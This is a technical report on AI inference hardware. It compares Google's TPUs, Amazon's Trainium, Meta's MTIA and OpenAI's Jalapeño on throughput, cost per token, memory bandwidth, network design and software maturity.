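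The larger array helps only if the model's matrices fill it. When a matrix is narrower than 256, the compiler pads it with zeros, and the padded cells do no useful work. This affects attention in particular. Each attention head works with vectors of a fixed length, the head dimension. In Meta's Llama 3 8B the head dimension is 128, so attention can use at most 50% of the array. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS it is 64, so the maximum is 25%. Nvidia's matrix units work on smaller tiles, and a head dimension of 64 wastes almost no capacity on an H100 or B200.

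A low ceiling slows prefill because arithmetic limits its speed. In decode, the array mostly waits for memory anyway, and padding probably does more harm there by wasting memory. Ibarra and colleagues describe a case in which half of each tile of the KV cache held padding, because the software was designed to pack four items together and some models had only two. A new layout doubled the usable cache. At 128 simultaneous requests, it raised throughput by 16.5% and cut the median time to first token by 95%, since requests no longer waited for space.

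Google can choose dimensions for Gemini that suit the arrays in its TPUs. Designers of open models who work on Nvidia GPUs have had little reason to fit their models to TPUs, so tests on open models may understate the performance Google gets from its chips.

### Joining thousands of chips

Google connects TPUs directly to one another instead of through central packet switches. Each Ironwood chip has six neighbors, two along each of three axes, and one rack holds 64 chips arranged as a 4 × 4 × 4 cube. Extra links join the two ends of every row, which turns the grid into a torus. In a row of eight chips, the extra link cuts the longest trip from seven hops to four.

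A row can also continue into another rack. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 chips, so 96 optical links leave the cube and run to optical circuit switches. Mirrors in these switches reflect light from one fiber into another, without reading the data or converting it to electrical signals. The mirrors can be set to connect a cube's opposite faces to each other, so that its 64 chips form their own torus, or to connect the cube to a second one, possibly in a different part of the building, to form a torus of 128 chips. A full pod has 144 cubes and therefore 13,824 optical links. Each switch has 288 ports, so 48 switches can join all 9,216 chips.

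When a chip or link fails, Google can route around it within seconds by moving mirrors. Very large groups of chips are still hard to keep intact, because any failure inside one disrupts it. Patel and colleagues report that in late 2025 Google supported groups of up to 2,048 chips.

For inference, the main attraction of TPUs is that they can spread a mixture-of-experts model over far more chips than the 72 GPUs in an Nvidia rack. The public tests have hardly used this capacity. The configurations that Ibarra and colleagues describe for their benchmark model spread its experts over eight processor dies, which takes only four Ironwood chips because each chip contains two dies.

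### Ironwood against Blackwell

Ironwood's rated specifications are close to those of Nvidia's Blackwell. Futurum's *Google Debuts Ironwood TPU to Drive Inference-Focused AI Architecture at Scale* lists 192 GB of HBM, 7.2 TB/s of bandwidth and 4.6 petaFLOPS at 8-bit precision. Patel and colleagues put its peak arithmetic and bandwidth about 10% below those of the GB200. They also argue that Nvidia's ratings overstate its chips' performance, because the ratings are based on a clock speed that the power supply can't sustain. In tests meant to maximize arithmetic, Blackwell reached only 70-odd percent of its rated peak.

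The September 2026 InferenceX test measured output directly. It ran Qwen3.5 397B, an open mixture-of-experts model, with 8-bit numbers on all chips and the benchmark's standard 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. The token counts include the prompts. The hourly costs and the last row of the table below are derived from ratios that Ibarra and colleagues report and are not themselves published figures.

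| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens/s per chip, at 20 tokens/s per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Implied cost per chip-hour | $1.21 | $1.73 | $2.26 |
| Tokens per dollar at that speed (B200 = 1) | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 tokens/s per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Implied tokens/s per chip at that speed | about 1,860 | about 2,170 | about 2,270 |

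At 20 tokens per second per user, Ironwood produced 5% more tokens per chip than the B200 and 50% more per dollar. These figures imply that an hour of B200 time costs 43% more than an hour of Ironwood time, so most of Ironwood's advantage per dollar came from its lower price. At 100 tokens per second per user, the whole advantage came from price. Ironwood's tokens were 19% cheaper than the B200's, even though the same price ratio implies that each Ironwood chip produced about 14% fewer of them.

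Part of the difference in hourly cost comes from supplier margins. Broadcom, which helps design TPUs and supplies them to Google, takes a large margin on the chip, but Patel and colleagues estimate that Nvidia sells at about four times its cost and earns its margin on the rest of the system too, including processors, switches and cables. Part also comes from simpler hardware, since a torus needs fewer switches and ports than a fully switched network. Only the simpler hardware reduces the real resources needed, and the published figures don't separate its effect from that of lower margins.

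The size of the lead also depends on who is paying. The $1.21 is the estimated hourly cost to a lab that buys TPUs. Google's own cost is an estimated $1.03 an hour, which raises the lead over the B200 to 77%. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that Anthropic would pay $1.60 an hour to rent Ironwood through Google's cloud. At that price, the lead over a B200 that the customer owned would shrink to about 14%, though this compares a rental price with an ownership cost.

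For an operator with no spare electricity, tokens per joule matter more than a low hourly cost. insideHPC puts a full pod's power at nearly 10 megawatts, or about 1.1 kilowatts per chip. At 9,364 tokens per second per chip, that is roughly 8.6 tokens per joule including prompt tokens, or about one per joule counting only output. The GPU figures from SemiAnalysis cover the whole facility's reserved power, so they aren't comparable with this estimate.

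Ironwood was slower to start answering. At the 20-token setting, its mean time to first token was 5.4 seconds, against 3.8 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300. When Ibarra and colleagues compared total response times instead, Ironwood's lead over the B200 narrowed to 8% at a median of 20 seconds, and at around 30 seconds the B200 was cheaper.

The test also excluded options available to Nvidia's customers, including 4-bit serving, where the GPUs keep their lead, and disaggregated serving on a 72-GPU rack. With disaggregated serving, a GB300 rack produced about 30% more output per dollar than Ironwood at medium response times, while Ironwood stayed competitive at short and long ones. That comparison seems to use Google's internal cost for the TPU. At the outside buyer's cost of $1.21, that lead would be about 50%.

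Ironwood ran both phases on the same chips in that comparison. Google has separated them for years when serving Gemini, but it hadn't finished the version for outside users. Ibarra and colleagues expected that version to close the gap within a few months. This is plausible, given how much the same change helps GPUs, but it isn't certain, and Nvidia's software keeps improving too.

### Software outside Google

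Outsiders could not make a comparison like this until Google had been running models on TPUs for a decade, largely because of software. Google's engineers mostly use JAX, the company's own programming framework. The main open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, were built around PyTorch, a rival framework that most GPU developers know. Google's earlier solution for vLLM translated PyTorch operations into JAX while the model ran. Its replacement, TorchTPU, makes a TPU work as an ordinary PyTorch device. TorchTPU was in private beta in early September 2026, and by mid-November Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page described it as open source.

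Better translation doesn't remove the need for low-level code written for the TPU. Google and its partners spent hundreds of engineering hours optimizing Qwen3.5, the first model they got running on TorchTPU. The chips had been using separate messages to send the ID numbers of the experts each token needs and the weight given to each expert. Merging the two messages saved about 80 microseconds per layer in tests on DeepSeek-V3. Across that model's 58 expert layers, this saves about 4.6 milliseconds per step, which is significant when a user receiving 100 tokens per second gets one every 10 milliseconds. Another change, reserving memory only for active requests, freed 76 GiB of HBM and raised output by 18% in one configuration.

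This work has to continue model by model. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a model whose dimensions fit the array takes weeks to get running, while one that fits badly needs new low-level code before its performance can match that on a GPU. They think it makes sense for Google to start with models that fit. If Google did so here, Qwen3.5 is a favorable test of the chip, and a model like GPT-OSS might do worse. In September, outside users also still lacked optimized versions of two techniques that long agent sessions depend on, speculative decoding with several guesses and moving KV caches to server memory.

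An earlier test shows how far assumptions about software and price can distort a result. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis published figures that put the previous TPU generation at a fifth of Nvidia's performance per dollar. Patel and colleagues objected that the serving software was only a couple of months old, and that no major customer paid the list price of $2.70 per chip-hour used in the calculation. The objection seems fair for a lab with its own compiler engineers, but the original figure might have been more useful to a small company that pays close to list price and relies on public software.

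### TPU 8i and its relatives

TPU 8i, the serving chip that Google announced in April 2026, addresses several of Ironwood's weaknesses. It has native 4-bit arithmetic and 288 GB of HBM, 50% more than Ironwood. Its 384 MB of SRAM, meant for KV caches, is triple Ironwood's.

How much of a conversation fits in SRAM depends on the model. Llama 3 70B needs about 1.3 GB of cache for 4,000 tokens, so one chip's SRAM would hold about 1,200 tokens even if it stored nothing else. The SRAM of 1,024 chips together would hold 1.2 million tokens, or about eight agent sessions at the median prompt length in the AgentX test. More tokens would fit with models that need less cache per token, but most of the cache for long sessions will still be in HBM.

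The network changes more radically, from a torus to a tiered layout called Boardfly, which cuts the longest trip between chips from 16 hops to seven. In a 1,024-chip torus arranged as an 8 × 8 × 16 grid, the longest trip goes halfway around a ring in each dimension (4 + 4 + 8). In Boardfly, four chips share a board, copper cables join eight boards into a group of 32 chips, and optical switches connect each of the 36 groups directly to every other group. A message needs to cross only its own group, one long link and the destination group. The pod has 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active.

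Gupta and Mugazambi say this improves latency by up to 50% for communication-heavy workloads. But delay doesn't depend only on the number of hops. In network tests that Ibarra and colleagues were preparing to publish, the old torus often delivered small messages between experts faster than Nvidia's switched network, even though Nvidia's network needs only one hop.

Google claims that TPU 8i delivers up to 80% more performance per dollar than Ironwood, particularly for fast service on large mixture-of-experts models, and up to twice the performance per watt. Its memory bandwidth of 8.6 TB/s is about 19% higher, which can't account for either gain alone. Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit weights would halve the data to read and, combined with the higher bandwidth, would let the chip read a model's weights about 2.4 times as fast. The shorter network paths should also help. Gupta and Mugazambi don't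 state which number formats they compared. If the gain comes largely from 4-bit weights, customers who keep 8-bit weights to preserve quality will see less of it.

The claim about power matters more for the world's serving capacity than the claim about price, because a data center with a fixed electricity supply can produce twice as many tokens if its chips deliver twice the performance per watt. No outside test has yet confirmed that the chips do so.

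In November 2026 Google added two more systems to the generation. TPU 8i Max puts two TPU 8i chips in one package. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* calculates that it should have 768 MB of SRAM and about 17.2 TB/s of bandwidth, compared with 22 TB/s for Nvidia's Rubin. Dotson (2026), in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*, writes that Google doubled the high-bandwidth memory, but Google Cloud mentions only double the bandwidth. Google also says the package fits twice the silicon into the same rack space and delivers more computing power per watt. The higher density saves floor space, but the package still has to power two chips, so any gain per watt must come from something else, such as shorter connections.

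The other addition, TPU 8tx, uses the same silicon as the training chip TPU 8t. It has AMD host processors, the Boardfly network and a hardware enclave that isolates a customer's data and model weights while the chip processes them. Google is aiming it at governments and regulated companies that want confidential inference.

Reports conflict on which process TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, uses to make TPU 8t and 8i, and on when customers will get them. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* reports that both use TSMC's 3-nanometer family of processes and will be available later in 2026. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* and NAND Research report a 2-nanometer process and availability in late 2027. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reports that the processor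 dies are apparently 2-nanometer and that the chips will be in operation later in 2026.

Google's technical description doesn't specify the manufacturing process, so the process remains uncertain. Google called both chips "coming soon" in April. In mid-November, Google Cloud still described all four systems that way, while listing Ironwood as generally available. Cloud customers therefore couldn't yet count on TPU 8i, even if Google was already running it internally.

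Google designed TPU 8t with Broadcom but turned to the Taiwanese firm MediaTek for TPU 8i, which changes who shares the revenue from the new generation. Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) says Google wants to avoid a markup of 15–20% in Broadcom's full-service arrangement. Part of any improvement in TPU 8i's cost per token may therefore come from a cheaper supplier.

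### Sales to outside customers

For most of their history, TPUs mainly served Google's own products. Google began renting them through its cloud in 2018 and now also lets customers install them in their own data centers. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) reports nearly 100 customers, including AI labs, trading firms, retailers and universities. Tom's Hardware reports that Meta recently became a customer.

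Anthropic is by far the most important. In October 2025 it committed to as many as one million TPUs, which Techzine's *Google launches long awaited Ironwood TPU for AI inferencing* equates with more than a gigawatt of capacity in 2026. The two figures agree with the 1.1 kilowatts per chip estimated from the pod's power. Patel and colleagues describe two parts to the deal:

- Anthropic buys 400,000 Ironwood chips directly from Broadcom in finished racks, for about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip.
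- It rents the other 600,000 from Google's cloud, for an estimated $42 billion, or $70,000 per chip. At $1.60 an hour, that would pay for about five years of continuous use. The rent also covers the building, power and operation.

The Next Web reports that the commitment has since grown to 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, enough for roughly three million chips if each needs as much power as an Ironwood. Ibarra and colleagues expect Anthropic to use more TPUs than Google DeepMind, Google's own AI laboratory, by 2029. These figures do not measure serving capacity, because Anthropic can move the chips between training and inference.

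Direct sales also helped Google with its own shortage of power. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that power was the main obstacle to deploying TPUs faster, and that Google could take up to three years to sign a framework contract with a new data-center supplier. Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company, installs the chips that Anthropic bought at sites belonging to the former cryptocurrency miners TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, which already had grid connections. Google agreed to cover the rent if Fluidstack couldn't pay. This sale probably brought extra AI capacity online sooner, but the scarce resource was the miners' electricity supply, which could have powered GPUs just as well.

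TPUs can also lower the price of AI computing for companies that don't use them. According to Patel and colleagues, OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia fleet by late 2025 without deploying any TPUs, because Nvidia preferred to invest in customers who might leave rather than cut its prices. OpenAI could spend the savings on more chips if someone could make and power them.

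## Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia and Meta's MTIA

Amazon's and Meta's original inference chips turned out not to be the right ones for serving large language models. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, bought the Israeli start-up Annapurna Labs in 2015 and, according to the newsletter UncoverAlpha, went on to develop Inferentia for running models and Trainium for training them. AWS now serves large language models on Trainium. Meta built its first inference chips for ranking posts and ads, and has had to redesign them for language models.

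### From Inferentia to Trainium

The first Inferentia, from 2019, suited the models of its day, many of which fit on a single chip. Serving a large language model requires fast memory and many chips that exchange partial results quickly. Large training runs need the same things, so training chips already had much of the hardware that serving later required. SemiAnalysis judged the first Trainium better at generative inference than at training. On Prime Day in 2024, Amazon ran a shopping assistant on more than 80,000 Inferentia2 and Trainium1 chips.

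Amazon intended Trainium2 for both training and inference. The chip draws about 500 watts and has 96 GB of HBM with 2.9 TB/s of bandwidth. Its most important customer is Anthropic, which committed in March 2024 to using Trainium and Inferentia and named AWS its primary training partner that November, according to SemiAnalysis. Trainium2 comes in groups of 16 or 64. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) reports that most of the chips went into groups of 64 because Anthropic needed the larger size to serve its models.

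Trainium's software also made the chip better suited to inference than to research training for a long time, according to *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026). A company that serves a model can spend months tuning code for one architecture and then use that code for billions of requests. But a researcher who tries several new architectures a week needs software that runs all of them tolerably well without tuning, which Trainium's did not do. Anthropic uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 for inference, both to answer customers' requests and to generate the sample answers that reinforcement learning needs.

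Amazon has since released software that lets ordinary PyTorch code run on Trainium with few changes. Chen and Patel tried the software on Trainium3 for a couple of weeks and liked it, though they hit several bugs and found it far less mature than CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Their article is about training software and gives little evidence on the cost of serving, but it suggests that Trainium became an inference chip through its software and customers, since Amazon never removed the training hardware.

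### How Trainium3 works

Trainium3, which Amazon released in December 2025, can do 2.52 petaFLOPS at 8 bits and has 144 GB of HBM with 4.9 TB/s of bandwidth. That is about half the 8-bit throughput of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator*. Amazon makes up the difference by linking more chips in its largest system, or UltraServer, which has 144 and matches the 8-bit throughput of a 72-GPU GB300 rack.

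Patel and colleagues describe several choices that favor serving. Trainium3 supports 4-bit numbers but processes them no faster than 8-bit ones, so the main benefit of 4-bit numbers is that decode reads less data. Its 16-bit arithmetic is no faster than Trainium2's, so training that needs wide formats gains less from the new chip. Like Trainium2, it has four stacks of HBM, but Amazon gained 70% more bandwidth by switching from Samsung to faster parts from SK Hynix and Micron.

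Trainium's cores work on tiles, which are rectangular blocks of a matrix. The compiler sets in advance when each tile moves from HBM into a core's SRAM, when the matrix unit multiplies it and where the result goes. While the matrix unit works on one tile, other units can fetch the next or finish the previous one. A GPU instead runs thousands of small threads, which its hardware schedules as the program runs.

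Measurements in *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) show that Trainium3's dedicated units for preparing data transfers let it reach its peak memory bandwidth even when each transfer is small. Nvidia's GPUs need larger transfers to reach theirs. The ability to use small transfers efficiently probably helps Trainium3 with decode, because serving programs usually store KV caches as many small blocks scattered through memory.

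The tradeoff is more work for programmers. AWS offers a low-level language, NKI, for engineers who want to control memory and scheduling, and Anthropic writes all its Trainium code in it. Most researchers would rather treat a chip's eight cores as one large processor. When Trainium3 came out, its software could combine only two cores, and Amazon did not plan to support groups of eight until mid-2026.

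Amazon also changed the network. Trainium2 connects 64 chips in a torus, like Google's. Trainium3 adds switches that connect every chip to every other, which suits mixture-of-experts models. The two main versions are an air-cooled system with 64 chips and a liquid-cooled system with 144. Patel and colleagues expected most of the chips made in 2026 to go into the smaller system, which can run in data centers without liquid cooling.

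### Amazon's efficiency figures

Amazon's main efficiency claims compare Trainium3 with Trainium2, not with GPUs. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers* lists up to 4.4 times the performance, 3.9 times the memory bandwidth, 4 times the performance per watt and over 5 times the output tokens per megawatt.

The first two figures compare whole systems of different sizes. Lockwood gives 83 petaFLOPS at 8 bits for the 64-chip Trainium2 system. The 144-chip Trainium3 system has 362, or 4.4 times as many. Each Trainium3 chip has about 1.9 times the arithmetic throughput and about 1.7 times the bandwidth of a Trainium2 chip.

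The fourfold gain in performance per watt can't be based on the same peak arithmetic as the 4.4-fold gain in performance. If it were, the larger system would draw only 10% more power than the smaller one, with more than twice as many chips. Each Trainium3 would then need about 245 watts, half as much as a Trainium2, while doing nearly twice the arithmetic and running faster memory. Amazon has also quoted a 40% gain in energy efficiency, which would imply roughly 690 watts per chip and is a much more believable comparison of the chips' rated performance. The fourfold figure probably comes from a particular workload.

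The fivefold gain in tokens per megawatt does come from a workload. AWS describes it as a result from real-world serving, at a similar latency for each user. A chip with 1.7 times the bandwidth can gain this much because of the shape of the speed-throughput curve. Take the example model from earlier, with 70 GB of weights and 1 GB of cache per user, and consider only memory limits:

| Minimum speed per user (tokens/s) | Trainium2 chip, total tokens/s | Trainium3 chip, total tokens/s | Ratio |
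|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 785 | 2,518 | 3.2 |
| 35 | 424 | 2,450 | 5.8 |
| 40 | 81 | 2,088 | 26 |

At 40 tokens per second, Trainium2 spends nearly all its time reading weights and can serve only two users, while Trainium3 can serve 52. The ratios per megawatt would be lower if Trainium3 draws more power. Amazon's figure is therefore plausible, but it applies to one unnamed model at one unstated speed.

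### Trainium against GPUs

Amazon's best-known comparison with GPUs is its claim that Trainium2 offers 30 to 40% better price-performance than GPUs from the H100's era. The claim doesn't apply to Trainium3 or Blackwell, and it is based on the prices AWS charges, which Amazon sets for both kinds of chip. At Trainium3's launch, Amazon said that several customers had cut training and inference costs by up to 50% with Trainium, and that the video company Decart got four times faster inference at half the cost of GPUs. These are customers' best results on their own workloads.

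Trainium3 joined the AgentX benchmark in late November 2026, with results submitted by Amazon. Chen and colleagues report that it delivered more tokens per dollar at all speeds than every other chip except Nvidia's Vera Rubin. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) gives the numbers for GLM-5.2/5.3, an open model with 744 billion parameters, at 4-bit precision. Trainium3 costs its owner an estimated $1.05 an hour, against $2.31 for a GB300. Dividing Trainium3's advantage in tokens per dollar by the ratio of these costs, 2.2, gives its output per chip relative to the GB300's, shown in the last column.

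| Speed per user (tokens/s) | Trainium3's tokens per dollar (GB300 = 1) | Implied tokens per chip (GB300 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| about 140 | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| about 190 | 2.18 | 0.99 |
| about 250 | 2.28 | 1.04 |
| about 350 | 2.01 | 0.91 |

Trainium3's lead over Nvidia's GB300 comes almost entirely from price. Even at its best point in the benchmark, a Trainium3 chip produced only 4% more than a GB300 (EconoTimes, *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark*, 2026).

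Still, equal output is a strong result for a chip with half the 8-bit arithmetic and about 60% of the bandwidth. Chen and colleagues credit the chip's design as well as Amazon's low costs. Another possible reason is that the software for Nvidia's racks was not yet well tuned for long agent sessions, as the earlier AgentX results suggested. If so, Nvidia could close part of the gap without new hardware.

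The price is lower partly because Annapurna, according to Patel and colleagues, puts more effort into cutting cost than into raising performance. It buys most components directly and leaves its design partners, Alchip and Marvell, much less profit than Broadcom earns on comparable projects. It also connects the processor to its memory with an organic layer, which is cheaper than silicon. Nvidia's margin accounts for much of the remaining difference. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar* bases the $2.31 on what a large cloud company pays to own the GPU. A company that rents Trainium3 gets only as much of the saving as AWS passes on.

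At peak performance, one request in ten took at least 4.5 seconds to produce its first token on Trainium3, compared with 1.8 seconds on the GB300. SemiAnalysis calls the Trainium3 results a preview that may change. The tested system is labeled "PDS", which appears to mean the air-cooled 64-chip version, so the liquid-cooled version may perform differently.

In Nvidia's own results, Vera Rubin produces 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3. If a Rubin costs $3.57 an hour, as Ibarra and colleagues estimated, it would have to produce about eleven times as many tokens as a Trainium3 to achieve this, with only 4.5 times the memory bandwidth. Nvidia may have compared the chips at a speed close to Trainium3's limit, and its figure probably also reflects better software.

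The test's ratio is based on dollars, so it doesn't answer the main question for a data center with a fixed power supply. Trainium3 may well draw less power than a GB300, but the ratio can't show how much less.

### Trainium3SR and Trainium4

In December 2026 Amazon announced Trainium3SR, a more specialized system that pairs Trainium3, which handles prefill, with a new SRAM-based chip that handles decode. Dotson (2026) reports in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* that Amazon's open model, Ergo, runs at 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and at up to 2,200 on the combined system. Amazon has also paired Trainium with Cerebras systems for the same purpose.

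The higher speed, 2,200 tokens per second, leaves about 0.45 milliseconds per token. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, estimate that Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, generating each token for a single user would require reading about 27.5 GB of weights. Doing so 2,200 times per second would take 60 TB/s, about the bandwidth of twelve Trainium3 chips, and leave almost no time for communication between chips. Speculative decoding would lower this requirement. Amazon also describes the system as more power-efficient, but tokens per watt can't be determined from the peak speed for one user. Trainium3SR is available only as a limited preview.

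Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027, is set to increase arithmetic performance more than memory bandwidth. According to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), Amazon now promises ten times Trainium3's arithmetic performance and five times its bandwidth, up from targets of six and four times a year earlier. Memory capacity will double, and up to 1,152 chips will be able to work as one system. These figures imply about 24.5 TB/s of bandwidth and 288 GB of memory per chip, close to what Nvidia's Rubin offers today.

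Arithmetic throughput grows twice as fast as bandwidth, which helps training and prefill more than decode. Amazon also built in redundancy for long training runs. It seems to be keeping Trainium general-purpose and leaving fast decode to a specialized companion chip. Patel and colleagues expected Trainium4 to use newer HBM, with eight stacks per chip instead of four.

Amazon used AI agents in its chip design work. The agents ran hundreds of power-saving experiments in parallel and made one important training circuit 30% more efficient in less than a week. This kind of work had previously taken engineers months.

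### Meta's chips for ranking

Meta (2026) reports that it has deployed hundreds of thousands of its Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA) chips for inference on ads and on the posts its apps show. Ranking models score these ads and posts, for example by estimating how likely someone is to click on an ad. They do not generate text, so tokens per watt is not a meaningful measure of their performance.

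Ranking also uses memory differently. Most of the model's data sits in embedding tables, which hold a row of numbers for each user, post or topic. For each candidate, the chip looks up a few scattered rows, runs them through fairly small networks and produces a score. It doesn't have to read the whole model repeatedly to finish one answer or store a KV cache that grows with a conversation.

Meta's early chips suited this pattern. MTIA 200 combined 256 MB of SRAM, for data the chip uses often, with 128 GB of low-power DRAM, a cheap kind of memory common in phones. The DRAM supplies only about 0.2 TB/s, which is enough when the chip needs a few rows at a time. But reading the 70 GB example model would take about 350 milliseconds, so one user would get around three tokens per second, compared with 114 on the example chip with HBM.

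Meta tested MTIA with its Llama language models, but the hundreds of thousands of deployed chips are evidence of success in ranking. Meta claims that MTIA is more efficient than general chips only for its "intended purposes". The ranking chips can still help with language models indirectly, because every GPU they replace becomes available for other work. How much capacity this adds depends on how many GPUs Meta would otherwise have used for ranking.

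### MTIA for language models

In March 2026 Meta announced four new generations. The dates and the performance figures are Meta's own.

| Chip | Main purpose | Status or plan in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | Training ranking models | In production |
| MTIA 400 | Ranking and generative AI | Lab tests complete, moving into data centers |
| MTIA 450 | Generative inference | Mass deployment in early 2027 |
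| MTIA 500 | Generative inference | Deployment in 2027 |

MTIA 300 has network chiplets in its package and dedicated engines for passing messages between chips. Meta built these parts for ranking, but they also help the later chips with generative models, according to StorageReview. MTIA 400 links 72 chips in a rack and has five times the 8-bit arithmetic throughput of its predecessor, according to Techzine. MTIA 450 doubles MTIA 400's HBM bandwidth.

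Memory bandwidth increases 4.5-fold and arithmetic throughput 25-fold from MTIA 300 to MTIA 500, according to The Decoder's *Meta unveils four generations of custom AI chips to cut inference costs*. The 25-fold figure probably compares 8-bit arithmetic on the MTIA 300 with 4-bit arithmetic on the MTIA 500. The bandwidth increase is the better guide to the gain in decode performance.

Meta has had some success with its inference chips but has long struggled to build a chip for training large generative models, according to a news report on LexisNexis. Bloomberg's *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026) reports that Meta said in March it would keep buying from others. It has agreed to buy 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, relies heavily on Nvidia and, according to Shan and colleagues, had become a TPU customer by November. The public information on MTIA's use for language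 models consists mostly of specifications and plans, with no outside measurement of tokens per watt or per dollar.

### When one company owns the chip, the software and the workload

A company that designs a chip for its own use knows which models the chip will run and how much traffic to expect. Meta could choose cheap, slow memory because it knew how its ranking models used it. Amazon can leave the hardest programming to its own engineers and Anthropic's.

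The owner can also fit the model to the chip. Amazon designed Ergo together with Trainium3SR. Xie and colleagues describe Ergo's architecture as conservative, with no major ideas newer than DeepSeek R1, from January 2025. It also uses a simpler function inside each expert than most open models do, which removes one matrix multiplication and its weights. Such a model is easier to run quickly on existing hardware, but its designers may pass up newer ideas that would make it better or cheaper to serve.

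Other companies' models can change while a chip is still in design. Constellation Research's *Meta launches new set of AI chips* quotes Meta's warning that AI models evolve faster than chips. For example, the first two MTIA generations lacked the bandwidth that language models need, and no software update could add it. Meta now plans a new chip about every six months. MTIA 400, 450 and 500 use the same racks, chassis and network, so Meta can replace the chips without rebuilding everything around them. But this schedule gives engineers less time to tune software for each chip.

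Microsoft has taken a similar path with Maia 200, an inference chip it introduced in January 2026. The chip has 216 GB of HBM and about 7 TB/s of bandwidth, close to Ironwood's figures. Microsoft claimed 30% better performance per dollar than the newest hardware in its own fleet, but outsiders can't check this without knowing which GPU Microsoft meant and what it paid for it. The large HBM capacity makes Maia 200 less dependent on one type of model than MTIA 200 was. Its main advantage over GPUs may be a lower price for similar output, as with Trainium.

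None of these companies relies only on its own chips. AWS plans to deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years, according to *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026), even as Amazon is preparing to sell Trainium3 outside its own cloud in 2027. A mixed fleet takes more work to program, but when a new model runs badly on the in-house chip, the company can serve it on GPUs until its engineers write better code.

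## OpenAI's Jalapeño, a chip for inference only

Like Amazon and Meta, OpenAI now designs its own chip as well as the models and software that run on it, but it had no earlier chip to adapt. Work on Jalapeño began in mid-2024, and OpenAI unveiled it in June 2026 as a chip designed from scratch for language-model inference (OpenAI, 2026). Broadcom turned the design into silicon, and the manufacturer Celestica is helping to build the boards and racks. OpenAI still needs other companies' chips to train its models.

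OpenAI advertises nine months from initial design to tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hires, which is still very fast. OpenAI used its own AI models in developing the chip, and Shan and colleagues report that AI assistance made the chip's matrix unit 10% smaller.

Jalapeño has a single compute die, about as large as a chip factory can print in one piece. Nvidia's packages have two.

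| Per package | Jalapeño | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Rated power | 700 W | 1,400 W | 1,800–2,300 W |
| HBM bandwidth | 15.4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 13.4 petaFLOPS | 15 petaFLOPS | 35 petaFLOPS |
| Bandwidth per rated watt | 22 GB/s | 5.7 GB/s | 10–12 GB/s |
| 4-bit arithmetic per rated watt | 19 teraFLOPS | 11 teraFLOPS | 15–19 teraFLOPS |

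Jalapeño and Rubin both use HBM4, the newest generation of HBM. At Rubin's lower power setting, the two chips do about the same amount of arithmetic per watt, but Jalapeño has nearly twice the memory bandwidth per watt, which suits decode.

The chip's performance depends heavily on using 4-bit numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* lists 3.4 petaFLOPS at 8 bits, a quarter of the 4-bit rate and about a third of what a GB300 can do. An operator that keeps its models at 8 bits to preserve quality would therefore lose much of the chip's advantage in prefill.

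### Removing the waits

A full Jalapeño rack holds 128 chips with a combined bandwidth of almost 2 petabytes per second. A model with a trillion 4-bit weights takes up half a terabyte, so the rack could in principle read the whole model nearly 4,000 times a second. Kimi K2.5, an open model of that size, reached 694 tokens per second for one user in OpenAI's tests, even though each token requires only a fraction of its weights. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributes the gap to long paths to memory, congestion and synchronization. Most of the chip's unusual features are meant to reduce these delays.

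**Memory slices** shorten the path to memory. On a GPU, any core can read any address, so requests pass through a large shared memory system and take a long time to return. GPUs hide the delay by doing other work, but a small batch doesn't provide enough. OpenAI divided Jalapeño into 64 groups of cores, each with its own slice of HBM. Software places weights and KV caches in the slice next to the cores that will use them, so most reads travel a short distance.

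**A separate network for collective operations** lets Jalapeño's cores combine partial results faster. On a GPU, cores often do this through shared memory, and each must wait until the others' writes have arrived. Jalapeño uses the separate network only for these operations and has a second, more flexible one for other traffic. Because the data's location is known, the software can schedule many of the collective operations while the cores do other arithmetic.

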